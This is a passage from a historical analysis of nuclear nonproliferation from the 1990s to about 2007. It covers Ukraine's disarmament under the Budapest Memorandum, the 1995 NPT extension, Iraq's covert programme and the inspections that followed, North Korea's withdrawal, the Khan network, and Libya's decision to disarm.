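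In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed on what Ukraine would receive for giving up its warheads. Russia would compensate Ukraine for the uranium in them with fuel for its nuclear power stations. In the first ten months, Russia would supply fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start the deliveries and promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling missiles, silos and bombers. Russia also agreed to cancel part of Ukraine's energy debt in return for the short-range warheads. President Boris Yeltsin made that promise in a private letter because his government feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same.

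On 5 December 1994 Ukraine joined the NPT, and the United States, Russia and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum. *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), the text published by the UN, records the three powers' promises to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, not to threaten or use force against it, and not to coerce it economically. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state. They would ask the Security Council to help Ukraine if it faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used". The signatories would consult if a question arose about any of these promises.

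The memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine, and it set no penalty for a breach. Ukrainian diplomats had asked for a binding treaty. American officials insisted on the word "assurances", because "guarantees" would have implied a readiness to fight. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both, so the Americans stated for the negotiating record that the word meant "assurance". Belarus and Kazakhstan received matching memoranda the same day.

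### Whether Ukraine made a mistake

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. On the Budapest Memorandum's anniversary in December 2026, Ukraine's foreign ministry called it proof that political assurances without enforcement do not work, according to UNN's *Why the Budapest Memorandum became a bitter lesson in Ukraine's history*. In *Річниця історичної помилки*, Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha (2026) called the memorandum a historic mistake and warned that if Russia profits from the war, other governments will conclude that the world rewards states for having nuclear weapons and punishes them for giving them up.

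The opposing view is that Ukraine never had a usable arsenal to keep. Soon after independence, officers of the rocket army in Ukraine spent a day briefing officials on what an independent force would require. Pifer reports that many warheads and missiles would reach the end of their service lives by the late 1990s. Ukraine had no test site and no data from Soviet tests, and replacing the warheads would have cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, while the economy was collapsing. Keeping the weapons would also have isolated the country. Leonid Kravchuk, president at the time, recalled an American threat of "economic sanctions and not only economic" (quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Иллюзия безопасности*, 2024). The National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024) concludes that Ukraine made a good trade, exchanging deteriorating warheads for fuel, debt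 relief and international standing.

The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* disputes the claim that Ukraine lacked the technical means to operate the weapons. American officials in 1993 thought Ukraine might be able to gain control over launches. But a launch system would have been of little use once the warheads expired, and Russia was very unlikely to service weapons meant to deter it. Ukraine might have kept a few warheads for some years, at great risk. Pifer himself asked, in an article reprinted by Middle East Transparent (2022), whether Russia would have acted as it did if Ukraine had kept some warheads.

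Yuri Kostenko, a minister in the Ukrainian government of the 1990s, made the stronger complaint when he told RBC-Ukraine that people should ask why the country got so little in return for giving up its nuclear weapons. Sybiha wants any future guarantee to state in advance the consequences of a breach, much as Baruch wanted in 1946. Ukraine probably could not have obtained this in 1994, since the United States had refused any commitment to fight and Russia would have had to agree to its own punishment.

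### The price of a permanent treaty

Five months after the Budapest meeting, the NPT's parties had to decide how long the treaty would last. Article X allowed a majority of them to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows that Canada's proposal to extend the treaty indefinitely had 111 sponsors, well over half of the parties. A group led by Indonesia preferred renewable 25-year periods, which would have let states without nuclear weapons keep asking what the nuclear-weapon states had done about disarmament.

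The president of the conference, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, avoided a vote by combining the extension with decisions on stricter reviews and on principles for disarmament. South Africa, which had joined the treaty less than four years earlier, helped broker the compromise. Malaysia's delegate objected that there was no consensus and that a secret ballot would have ended differently. He called the extension a "carte blanche" for the nuclear-weapon states. Iran's delegate said the accompanying decisions made the extension conditional, but nothing in the arrangement would end the treaty if the nuclear-weapon states failed to disarm. The other parties had given up the possibility of letting the treaty lapse, which was their best means of pressure.

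The nuclear-weapon states had made one concession before the conference opened. On 11 April 1995 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 984, which took note of their promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear-weapon parties. China's promise was unconditional, while the other four made an exception for a party that attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed state. The Council also said it would act if anyone attacked or threatened such a party with nuclear weapons. Unlike Resolution 255 of 1968, the resolution had the support of all five powers, but it did not meet India's old objections about non-parties and the veto.

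Arab governments wanted action on Israel before they accepted a permanent treaty. The United States, Russia and Britain sponsored a resolution on the Middle East, which UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes as part of the package for the extension. The NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Resolution on the Middle East* (1995) called on every state in the region "without exception" to join the treaty and accept full inspection. It also asked all parties, and the nuclear-weapon states in particular, to help create a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. It did not name Israel, as Jordan had wanted, and it set no deadline. Syria refused to support either the extension or the resolution unless Israel joined.

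The United Arab Emirates, Djibouti and Oman acceded by January 1997, leaving Israel the only state in the region outside the treaty. The resolution could not bind Israel, and in 2010 the parties were still expressing concern about the lack of progress, according to the United Nations (2015).

### What India, Israel and Pakistan lacked

The table compares the states that joined with the three that did not, as things stood between about 1989 and 1998.

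| State | Changed threat | Changed government | Outside payment | Regional reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Cuban troops left Angola | Reforming president, end of apartheid | No direct payment, but an end to isolation | No nuclear rival |
| Argentina, Brazil | Rivalry eased | Civilians replaced the military | Better access to technology | Mutual inspection |
| France, China | Cold War ended | No | None, but they kept their arsenals | No |
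| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | Ukraine still feared Russia | Newly independent | Fuel and aid, with debt relief for Ukraine | Russia kept its weapons |
| India | China still armed, Pakistan close to a bomb | Several, with the same nuclear policy | No offer that outweighed the bomb | Refused Pakistan's offers |
| Israel | Some progress towards peace | Several, with the same nuclear policy | American aid without joining | Neighbours in the treaty, but Iraq had cheated |
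| Pakistan | India still stronger | Civilian rule, but the army kept control of the bomb | Aircraft and aid, refused in 1998 | Offered, but India refused |

None of the four conditions was present in every case of joining, and there are too few cases to separate their effects precisely. A new government mattered where it distrusted the old nuclear programme or wanted to change the country's international position, as in South Africa, Argentina and Brazil. In India and Israel, successive governments kept the same policy. Pakistan returned to civilian rule in 1988, but its elected leaders did not control the nuclear programme.

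Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for payment, and it would have had to spend heavily to turn them into a working deterrent. Payment was less of an incentive for Israel, which already received American aid and aircraft without joining the treaty. In 1998 Pakistan turned down Clinton's offer of aid in return for not testing a nuclear weapon, because India had just tested its own.

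South Africa gave up a working arsenal after the main outside threat had gone. Ukraine still feared a nuclear-armed neighbour, but it did not fully control its weapons and could not maintain them alone. No state in this group gave up bombs that it could use and maintain itself while it still faced the enemy they were meant to deter. Israel would have had to do that to join, and by the 1990s so would India and Pakistan. France and China did not face this choice because the treaty let them keep their arsenals.

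## 1991 to 2003: secret violations in Iraq and North Korea's withdrawal

While the last holdouts were joining the treaty, inspectors found that two of its parties had been breaking it. Iraq, a party since 1969, had run a secret enrichment programme during the 1980s, part of it on a site that the IAEA visited twice a year. North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared. When inspectors asked to look for evidence of this, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

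### The raid on Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq two research reactors, together called Osirak, for the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraq had wanted a type better suited to making plutonium. That September Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the larger reactor in under two minutes, before it had started up. The United States condemned the raid, but documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Osirak Air Raid* show that President Reagan approved a plan to limit Israel's punishment.

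Many American and Israeli politicians later credited Israel's raid on the Osiraq reactor with preventing Saddam Hussein from getting a nuclear bomb before the 1991 Gulf War. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, argues that it did not. Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have produced ranged from about 1 kg a year (the CIA) to 8 kg (Israel), and a bomb needs several kilograms. To make enough for one weapon, Iraqi staff would have had to move heavy radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times, with French technicians on the site. They would also have used extra fuel, which France could have stopped supplying.

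After the raid, Saddam freed the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and set him to work on a bomb. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists to 7,000. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, because leaving would have revealed what Iraq intended.

Reiter also summarises the best opposing case, by Jeremy Tamsett, which is that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, and that this proved so difficult that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, accepts part of each argument, arguing that the attack started a covert weapons programme but also pushed it onto a slower technical route. The State Department's intelligence branch had already judged that the raid might have done more harm than good, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor*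 (2021).

The disagreement is about what Iraq would have done if the reactor had survived, and much of the evidence comes from Iraqi scientists who had reason to blame Israel. Jafar repeatedly told UN inspectors that Iraq had obeyed every rule at Osirak. Two of those inspectors, Davis and Kay, wrote in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that Iraq's real intentions there remained unknown. Saddam's 1975 boast suggests that he wanted a bomb well before the raid. But the raid did move the work from a reactor that foreigners would have watched to buildings that none of them entered.

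### Behind the earth banks

Inspectors who visited Tuwaitha in the 1980s saw its declared reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first team after the war, recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that Iraqi escorts took inspectors to only two or three facilities. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high, which Iraq had built to protect against air attack, hid the rest. In some of the hidden buildings, Iraqi scientists were testing ways to enrich uranium.

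The IAEA could have demanded a special inspection of such undeclared places, but it had never done so. Davis and Kay found no record of any government asking for one in Iraq or offering evidence to justify it. The Agency's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence services.

Iraq's main method of enriching uranium was electromagnetic separation. A machine called a calutron sends a beam of electrically charged uranium through a strong magnetic field. The heavier uranium-238 follows a slightly wider curve than the uranium-235, so separate collectors can catch the two. The United States had used calutrons during the Second World War and then dropped them for cheaper methods, and experts did not expect anyone to go back to them. The parts were ordinary laboratory and industrial goods that no export list controlled. Iraq ordered the large iron cores for the magnets from Europe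 as rough castings, which revealed little about their purpose, and finished them at home.

The production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, was to have 70 separators, and eight were running when American aircraft bombed it in 1991. It had produced about 600 g of uranium at an average enrichment of 4 per cent. At full capacity it could have made 15 to 30 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for its first bomb, assuming the whole plant worked as designed, which they thought uncertain.

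Iraq also had a quicker plan, which its officials disclosed to the IAEA in August 1995. In a crash programme begun shortly after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had meant to make a weapon from highly enriched reactor fuel that was under safeguards, as ExportControls.info explains. Inspectors visited Tuwaitha only every six months, and by the IAEA's estimates of how fast a state can convert such fuel, Iraq might have converted it between two visits.

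### Disarmament under Resolution 687

On 3 April 1991, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq, as a condition of the Gulf War ceasefire, to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and the plants connected with it. The IAEA would inspect any site it chose and destroy or remove what it found, while a new UN commission did the same for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Iraq accepted, and on 18 April declared that it had no weapons-usable nuclear material.

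The first team arrived in May and found that the Iraqis had stripped buildings of equipment and spread rubble from elsewhere to cover the traces. At Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to make transformers, the electricity supply was far too large for that. Veterans of the Manhattan Project recognised the layout of a calutron plant in the team's photographs. A defector who said he had worked on the Iraqi project as an electrical engineer confirmed this. American reconnaissance meanwhile showed Iraqis digging up and moving large metal discs, which turned out to be the calutrons' magnets.

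The second team looked for the discs. On 23 June guards kept it out of a military camp, and when it got in three days later, the camp was empty. On 28 June it arrived unannounced at another camp, near Falluja. While guards argued at the gate, inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove 30 km around the camp to catch up with the convoy. They photographed its load, and Iraqi security men fired on them.

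On 7 July, as a Council deadline approached, Iraq admitted that it had worked on three methods of enrichment. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. In September another team seized papers from two offices in Baghdad, and Iraqi troops held the team in the car park for days because it refused to return them. One of the papers was a progress report on a bomb design.

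The IAEA blew up more than 50,000 square metres of factory and laboratory space and destroyed or disabled about 1,900 pieces of equipment. The last weapons-usable material left Iraq in February 1994. These figures come from IAEA reports to the Council, excerpted in FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. Iraq kept hiding parts of its centrifuge and weapons work until August 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the programme, fled the country.

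No other party to the NPT has had to accept inspection on these terms. Iraq had just lost a war, and economic sanctions stayed in force during the inspections. Even so, the inspectors travelled unarmed, watched by Iraqi security forces, and had to negotiate access at site after site.

### New powers for inspectors

Iraq had shown that a state could pass inspection at one building while enriching uranium in another. In 1992 the IAEA's Board confirmed that comprehensive safeguards agreements already gave the Agency the right to conduct special inspections. The following year it set up a voluntary scheme for states to report their nuclear imports and exports. The Agency also began accepting intelligence from member governments, including satellite photographs.

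Environmental sampling came into use in 1996. Enrichment and reprocessing release microscopic particles that settle on surfaces and are very hard to remove completely. Inspectors wipe walls and equipment with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in the particles collected. If a state says that a plant enriches uranium to 5 per cent and the cloth carries particles enriched to 90 per cent, the state has to explain the discrepancy. Cooley, Kuhn and Donohue report in *The IAEA Environmental Sampling Programme* that the first samples came mainly from enrichment plants and from hot cells, the shielded rooms where operators handle highly radioactive material.

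The IAEA could take such samples wherever it already had access, but it needed each state's consent for wider access. In 1995, according to the Acronym Institute, the Board therefore put the reforms that existing agreements allowed into effect at once. It turned the rest into a new legal text, the Model Additional Protocol, which it approved in May 1997.

A state that adopts the protocol must describe every building on its nuclear sites, whatever is inside. It must also report its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and any manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can go to any place on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there on another visit. At Tuwaitha, they could have gone behind the earth banks. Tarmiya would have been harder to inspect, because it was far from any declared site and somebody would first have had to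 tell the inspectors where to look.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure of the inspection system where the protocol applies, whereas the older system missed undeclared plants several times. The newer record includes only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and it excludes any violations that went undetected. The protocol is also optional, so a government planning to cheat could stay out of it.

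### The false alarm of 2003

By 1998 the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq could still make weapons material in any useful amount. It added that this was not proof, and that it was prudent to assume Iraq had kept documents and some components. Inspections stopped that year. According to Routledge's description of its book *Dismantling the Iraqi Nuclear Programme*, they stopped because they had become politicised, and the monitoring system the IAEA had built could have contained any attempt to restart the programme.

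In 2002 the American and British governments claimed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They pointed to aluminium tubes that they thought were for centrifuges, and to reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Niger. Inspectors went back in November. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived programme, that the tubes were probably for rockets and that the documents about Niger were not authentic. The invasion began within two weeks, and the occupying forces found no nuclear programme. Hymans (2014) writes that inspections and sanctions had reduced the programme to nothing during the 1990s, but that the two governments did not recognise this until after the war.

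Before 1991, governments relied too heavily on clean inspection results, but in 2003 two of them gave such results too little weight. Iraq was partly responsible for the later distrust, because it had lied for years and its new denials sounded the same as its old ones. Inspectors can prove that a country has a centrifuge by finding one, but they cannot prove that it has none because they cannot search the whole country, so other governments have to decide how much doubt they will accept.

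### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea acceded to the NPT on 12 December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union made this a condition for selling it power reactors, which it never received. The treaty gave it eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but the agreement took effect in April 1992, more than six years after accession. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear and Missile Diplomacy, 1985-2022*, North Korea made its compliance conditional on the United States removing its nuclear weapons from South Korea, which it did in 1991.

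The following month North Korea sent the IAEA its first report. It listed a small working reactor at Yongbyon, two much larger ones under construction and a "radiochemical laboratory", which was actually a plant for separating plutonium. The reactors were North Korea's own work, based on a British design from the 1950s. If completed, the middle-sized one alone could have made 40 to 50 kg of plutonium a year.

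North Korean officials also showed the inspectors a little plutonium, less than 100 g. They said it came from damaged fuel rods and that they had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, explains how laboratory analysis showed that the claim of a single separation was false. Separation leaves liquid waste containing traces of plutonium, which should match the plutonium product from the same batch. The North Korean waste and product did not match, and the samples showed that the country had separated plutonium several times. They did not show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

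Inspecting the waste might have settled the question. The United States gave the IAEA satellite pictures of two undeclared structures of the kind that hold nuclear waste. North Korea had tried to disguise them with trees, and it refused to let inspectors in, saying that both were military. In February 1993 Director General Hans Blix demanded a special inspection, using a power that the Agency had not used before (International Peace Institute, 2010). North Korea refused again, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would withdraw from the treaty.

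On 1 April 1993 the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported this to the Security Council. The Council had declared in January 1992 that it would take "appropriate measures" if the IAEA notified it of a violation, but on 11 May it only called on North Korea to comply. The vote was 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. China could veto anything stronger and had insisted that the text not mention sanctions. North Korea warned that it would treat sanctions as an act of war, a serious threat because its artillery could reach Seoul. The United States turned to direct talks, and on 11 June North Korea agreed to suspend its withdrawal, one day before it would have taken effect.

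### The Agreed Framework

In May 1994 North Korean engineers unloaded the small reactor's fuel. The IAEA had asked them to unload it so that inspectors could tell where each rod had sat, since the pattern of use would show whether this was the reactor's original fuel, as North Korea claimed. The engineers mixed up the rods, which made that analysis almost impossible. The IAEA's Board cut off most technical aid to North Korea, and North Korea left the agency. On 16 June the United States proposed sanctions in the Security Council. The next day former president Jimmy Carter was in Pyongyang, where Kim Il Sung offered to freeze the programme in return for American concessions.

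The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October. North Korea would freeze the Yongbyon plants under IAEA monitoring, eventually dismantle them, and remain in the NPT. An American-led consortium would build it two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003. The reactors would cost about 4 billion dollars, with South Korea and Japan paying most of it. Until they were finished, the United States would arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil. North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until much of the reactor work was complete, but it had to do so before it received the key nuclear components. Inspectors therefore expected to wait at least five years to see the two waste sites.

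American critics complained that North Korea was being rewarded for stopping what it had already promised not to do. The complaint is fair, but the critics had no convincing alternative. The United States chose to stop further separation of plutonium and leave unresolved how much North Korea already had. The freeze on separation held for eight years, and seals and cameras at Yongbyon confirmed it.

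The rest of the agreement went badly. The power reactors fell years behind schedule, partly because Congress was reluctant to pay the American share, and builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002. In October American officials announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. North Korea later said that the officials had misrepresented its words. The consortium stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea responded by lifting the freeze. On 22 December North Korean staff began cutting the IAEA's seals and disabling its cameras, and five days later North Korea ordered the inspectors out.

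### One day's notice

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. Article X requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had given notice in March 1993 and had suspended that notice with one day left.

The treaty has no provision for pausing a notice. Other parties and the Security Council are supposed to have three months to respond, and North Korea's reading would let a state use up that time years in advance and then leave almost immediately. In 1993 North Korea had given American and South Korean military exercises and bias at the IAEA as its reasons for leaving. The United States, Britain and Russia, the treaty's depositaries, had questioned whether these were "extraordinary events" under Article X. If the 2003 announcement counts as a new notice, the withdrawal took effect that April.

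The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records that neither the parties, the depositaries nor the Security Council ever issued an agreed statement on North Korea's withdrawal. At a treaty meeting in 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that nobody had to rule on the withdrawal. The parties had good reasons to avoid a ruling. Accepting the withdrawal would have meant conceding that a state could break the treaty and then leave it, while rejecting it would have left them with a member that was openly building bombs and that they had no means of stopping.

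The Board reported North Korea to the Council again on 12 February 2003. The Council did not respond until 9 April, when it only expressed concern. China and Russia opposed a condemnation. The United States did not press hard for one, since it was at war in Iraq and wanted China to help bring North Korea into talks with its neighbours. In the six-party talks that followed, which also included South Korea, Japan and Russia, North Korea promised in September 2005 to give up its nuclear programme in return for aid and security guarantees.

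### Sanctions after the first test

North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later, more than thirteen years after the Board's first report, the Council unanimously imposed sanctions in Resolution 1718, which banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons, luxuries, and goods for its nuclear and missile programmes. The resolution also demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the treaty, wording that suited both the governments that considered the withdrawal legally valid and those that did not.

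In 2007 North Korea shut down Yongbyon and readmitted the IAEA, but inspectors left again on 16 April 2009 and have not been back. After further tests, the Council extended the sanctions, which by the end of 2017 covered most of North Korea's exports and capped its oil imports. China and Russia voted for all of these measures, but in 2022 they vetoed another round, and in 2024 Russia ended the mandate of the UN experts who reported on breaches. North Korea and Russia signed a defence treaty the same year.

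In 2026 North Korea is still producing material for warheads, and the sanctions formally remain in force. The IAEA's Director General still briefs the Board about the country, but the agency has no inspectors there. If inspectors ever return, their powers will depend on whatever new agreement North Korea accepts. Carlson, writing for the website 38 North, expects North Korea to resist any right of access across the country.

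### Whether a violator may leave with what it built

Few lawyers dispute that a party may withdraw from the NPT, or that it must still answer for breaches it committed as a party. They disagree about what else it owes after leaving. A comprehensive safeguards agreement normally lasts only while the state is a party to the NPT, so inspectors lose their right of access when it withdraws. The state can then use the reactors and material it acquired as a party to make weapons.

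One remedy is to take back what the state bought. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, the Council encouraged suppliers to include in their contracts a right to recover nuclear goods from a buyer that leaves the treaty or breaks its safeguards agreement. This would have achieved little in North Korea, which built the Yongbyon reactors itself. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former deputy head of the IAEA, has proposed that the Council decide in advance that if a state leaves after a non-compliance finding, its plants and material stay under inspection permanently. That would cover home-built reactors too, but the Council would still have to get the state to admit inspectors, which it failed to do in 1993, when North Korea was a party to the treaty and had no bomb.

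In the same resolution the Council promised to take up any notice of withdrawal without delay. Several Western governments have wanted to go further and make the consequences automatic. Iran and some non-aligned states object that this would rewrite Article X without an amendment, and would place new duties on states without nuclear weapons while the nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons. The treaty's review conferences have discussed the question repeatedly without agreeing on any binding change, so Article X remains as it was in 1968. Iran is threatening to use it, and people drafting agreements on AI are deciding what withdrawal terms to copy.

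## 2003 to 2016: Libya, Syria and the exception for India

In March 2003, shortly before American troops invaded Iraq, Libya opened secret talks with Britain and the United States about its weapons programmes. Libya, a party to the NPT, had been breaking its safeguards agreement for about twenty years. It had bought most of its enrichment equipment from Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's centrifuges. Libya gave up its programme and received no promise of protection. India, which had never joined the treaty, kept its bombs and gained access to foreign reactors and fuel in the same decade.

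### Khan's customers

In the 1980s Khan began selling abroad through middlemen like those who had supplied Pakistan. His customers included Iran and North Korea. According to openDemocracy, Iranian officials paid him about $3 million in a Dubai hotel room in 1987 for centrifuge designs. Iran struggled to obtain the parts, so in 1993 it agreed to buy machines and components, which became the basis of its enrichment programme at Natanz.

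Libya placed the largest order. Its officials first met Khan in January 1984. They told inspectors that they turned down his offer because the work was beyond them. Pauly writes in *They Will Laugh at Us* (2025) that Khan turned them down, for much the same reason. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) gives a clearer account of the later purchases. In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. After September 2000 it ordered 5,000 of a better model, then doubled the order. Around the end of 2001 it received documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon.

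RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* estimates that a plant of 10,000 centrifuges needs roughly a million parts. Khan's associates took over a factory in Malaysia to machine many of them. In Johannesburg, investigators later found a system for running 1,000 centrifuges. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that the finished plant could have made enough uranium for several bombs a year. The IAEA traced the goods to thirteen countries, most of them members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It was especially worried that much of the network's know-how, including weapon design information, existed as computer files, which are easy to copy and pass on.

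IAEA inspectors had worked in Libya since 1980 without discovering any of this. American and British intelligence services discovered it by recruiting informants inside Khan's network. In October 2003 they intercepted the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, and in the Italian port of Taranto removed five containers of centrifuge parts, listed on the manifest as "used machine parts". Business Recorder reported that they missed another consignment, from Turkey, which reached Libya in March 2004. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him.

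### A rule for every state

Khan's sales exposed a gap in the NPT, whose export rule did not bind Pakistan. On 28 April 2004 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to give binding orders to all UN members. Every state must refuse to help "non-state actors", meaning people or groups acting without a government's lawful authority, who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Each state must also make such attempts a crime, guard sensitive material and control its exports. The resolution bound India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea to some of the duties that the NPT's supporters had long wanted them to accept, without requiring them to sign anything.

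The resolution does not limit governments' own arsenals. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, voted for it but objected to fifteen states legislating for the whole world. India said it would not accept obligations from treaties it had not joined. A committee collects reports on each state's laws and helps to arrange technical assistance, but it has no inspectors and cannot penalise a government that does nothing. The definition of a non-state actor is also hard to apply to Khan, whose case prompted the resolution. Pakistan said that he had acted on his own. If Pakistani officials had authorised his sales, he would not have been a non-state actor, though Pakistan would still have had a duty to control its exports.

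### Libya's bargain

Muammar Gaddafi took power in 1969 and began seeking a bomb the next year. Libya ratified the NPT in 1975 because the Soviet Union required it before supplying a research reactor. By the 1990s Libya was under UN and American sanctions, largely over the 1988 bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, which killed 270 people. In August 1998 the United States and Britain offered to suspend the UN sanctions if Libya handed over two suspects for trial. The American sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with its weapons programmes. Pauly thinks separating the two demands helped, because Libya could concede one and see whether it got what it was promised.

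Libya surrendered the Lockerbie suspects in April 1999. Secret talks with the United States began the next month, and Martin Indyk, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that Libya offered at the first meeting to end its weapons programmes. The Clinton administration wanted to settle the Lockerbie case first. Its intelligence agencies saw no urgent threat from Libya, and the victims' families opposed moving on to anything else.

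When Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam approached British intelligence in early 2003, Libya was still denying that it had a nuclear weapons programme. The seizure of the *BBC China* made that much harder to deny. Britain and the United States told Libya's intelligence chief about the seizure but kept it from the press, and within two weeks Libya had let in a team of experts. In November the CIA gave the Libyans a recording of Khan discussing the centrifuges with the head of their programme. The Libyans then admitted that they had wanted a bomb and handed over the warhead designs.

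On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and admit inspectors. By September 2004 all the material it had bought from Khan had left the country. The United States lifted most of its sanctions that year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

### Why Gaddafi agreed

President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's decision to disarm. Cheney often pointed out that Libya's announcement came five days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. Indyk replied that Libya had offered to disarm four years before the war. In *Who "Won" Libya?*, Jentleson and Whytock accept that American force mattered but doubt that it mattered most. They give more weight to the sanctions, to what the ship's seizure revealed about Libya's programme, and to repeated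 assurances that the United States wanted Libya to change its policy and would leave Gaddafi in power.

Pauly argues that the assurances were decisive. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Bush sent word through Algeria's president that if Gaddafi did not get rid of his weapons, the United States would destroy them "and destroy everything", but Gaddafi went on buying centrifuges. Saddam's capture nearly wrecked the agreement because Gaddafi again feared he would be next, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, had to phone to reassure him.

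Another explanation is that Libya had little to give up. In interviews that Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer describes in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, some Libyan officials said that the country had not had much of a programme. Others, including the programme's head, thought they had been about five years from a weapon, which she considers unrealistic. If Gaddafi believed the more optimistic officials, he thought he was making a large sacrifice.

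The dates count against the simplest versions of the first two accounts. Libya offered to disarm in 1999 and then ordered its large plant, so the prospect of better relations had not been enough. It kept buying after Bush's threat, so fear had not been enough either. In the autumn of 2003 Gaddafi learned that his enemies had proof and had chosen not to publish it, and he became much more cooperative. But most of the evidence about his thinking comes from his son and officials who resented any suggestion that Iraq had frightened them. Few American records are open, and the war may have mattered more than they admitted.

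### What other governments learned from 2011

Gaddafi had asked for a security guarantee but did not get one. Braut-Hegghammer reports that one of his main worries was that Western powers might support a popular uprising against him once he had disarmed. By 2005 many Libyan officials already regretted the agreement, because it had brought less investment and respect than they expected. In 2006 Britain and Libya signed a joint letter promising not to use force against each other.

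In 2011 Britain, the United States and other NATO members bombed Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, after the Security Council had authorised the protection of civilians. Rebels killed him that October. According to Pauly, the 2003 bargain hardly came up when President Obama's advisers debated the intervention. A few junior staff warned that countries such as Iran might conclude that they needed nuclear weapons, but the advisers moved on to other matters.

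According to the Stimson Center, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for loading his equipment onto a ship and handing it to the West. North Korea's state news agency said in 2016 that Libya and Iraq had been destroyed after giving up their nuclear programmes. When Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, proposed the "Libya model" for Iran in 2025, Iran firmly rejected it, according to The New Arab's *Can the Libya model work for Iran's nuclear programme?* (2025).

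These statements probably overstate how much Libya changed anyone's mind. Snyder (2011), in *The "Libya Model" and What's Next in North Korea*, notes that North Korea had rejected the Libyan example long before Gaddafi fell, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Libya probably would not have had a working weapon by 2011 whatever it had done. But the intervention made it harder for the United States to persuade other hostile governments that they could disarm and survive.

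### Syria's reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert near Deir el-Zour, in eastern Syria. The United States later said the building was a reactor for making plutonium and that Syria had built it with North Korean help. Syria, a party to the NPT, denied this, levelled the site and let IAEA inspectors visit it only once, in 2008.

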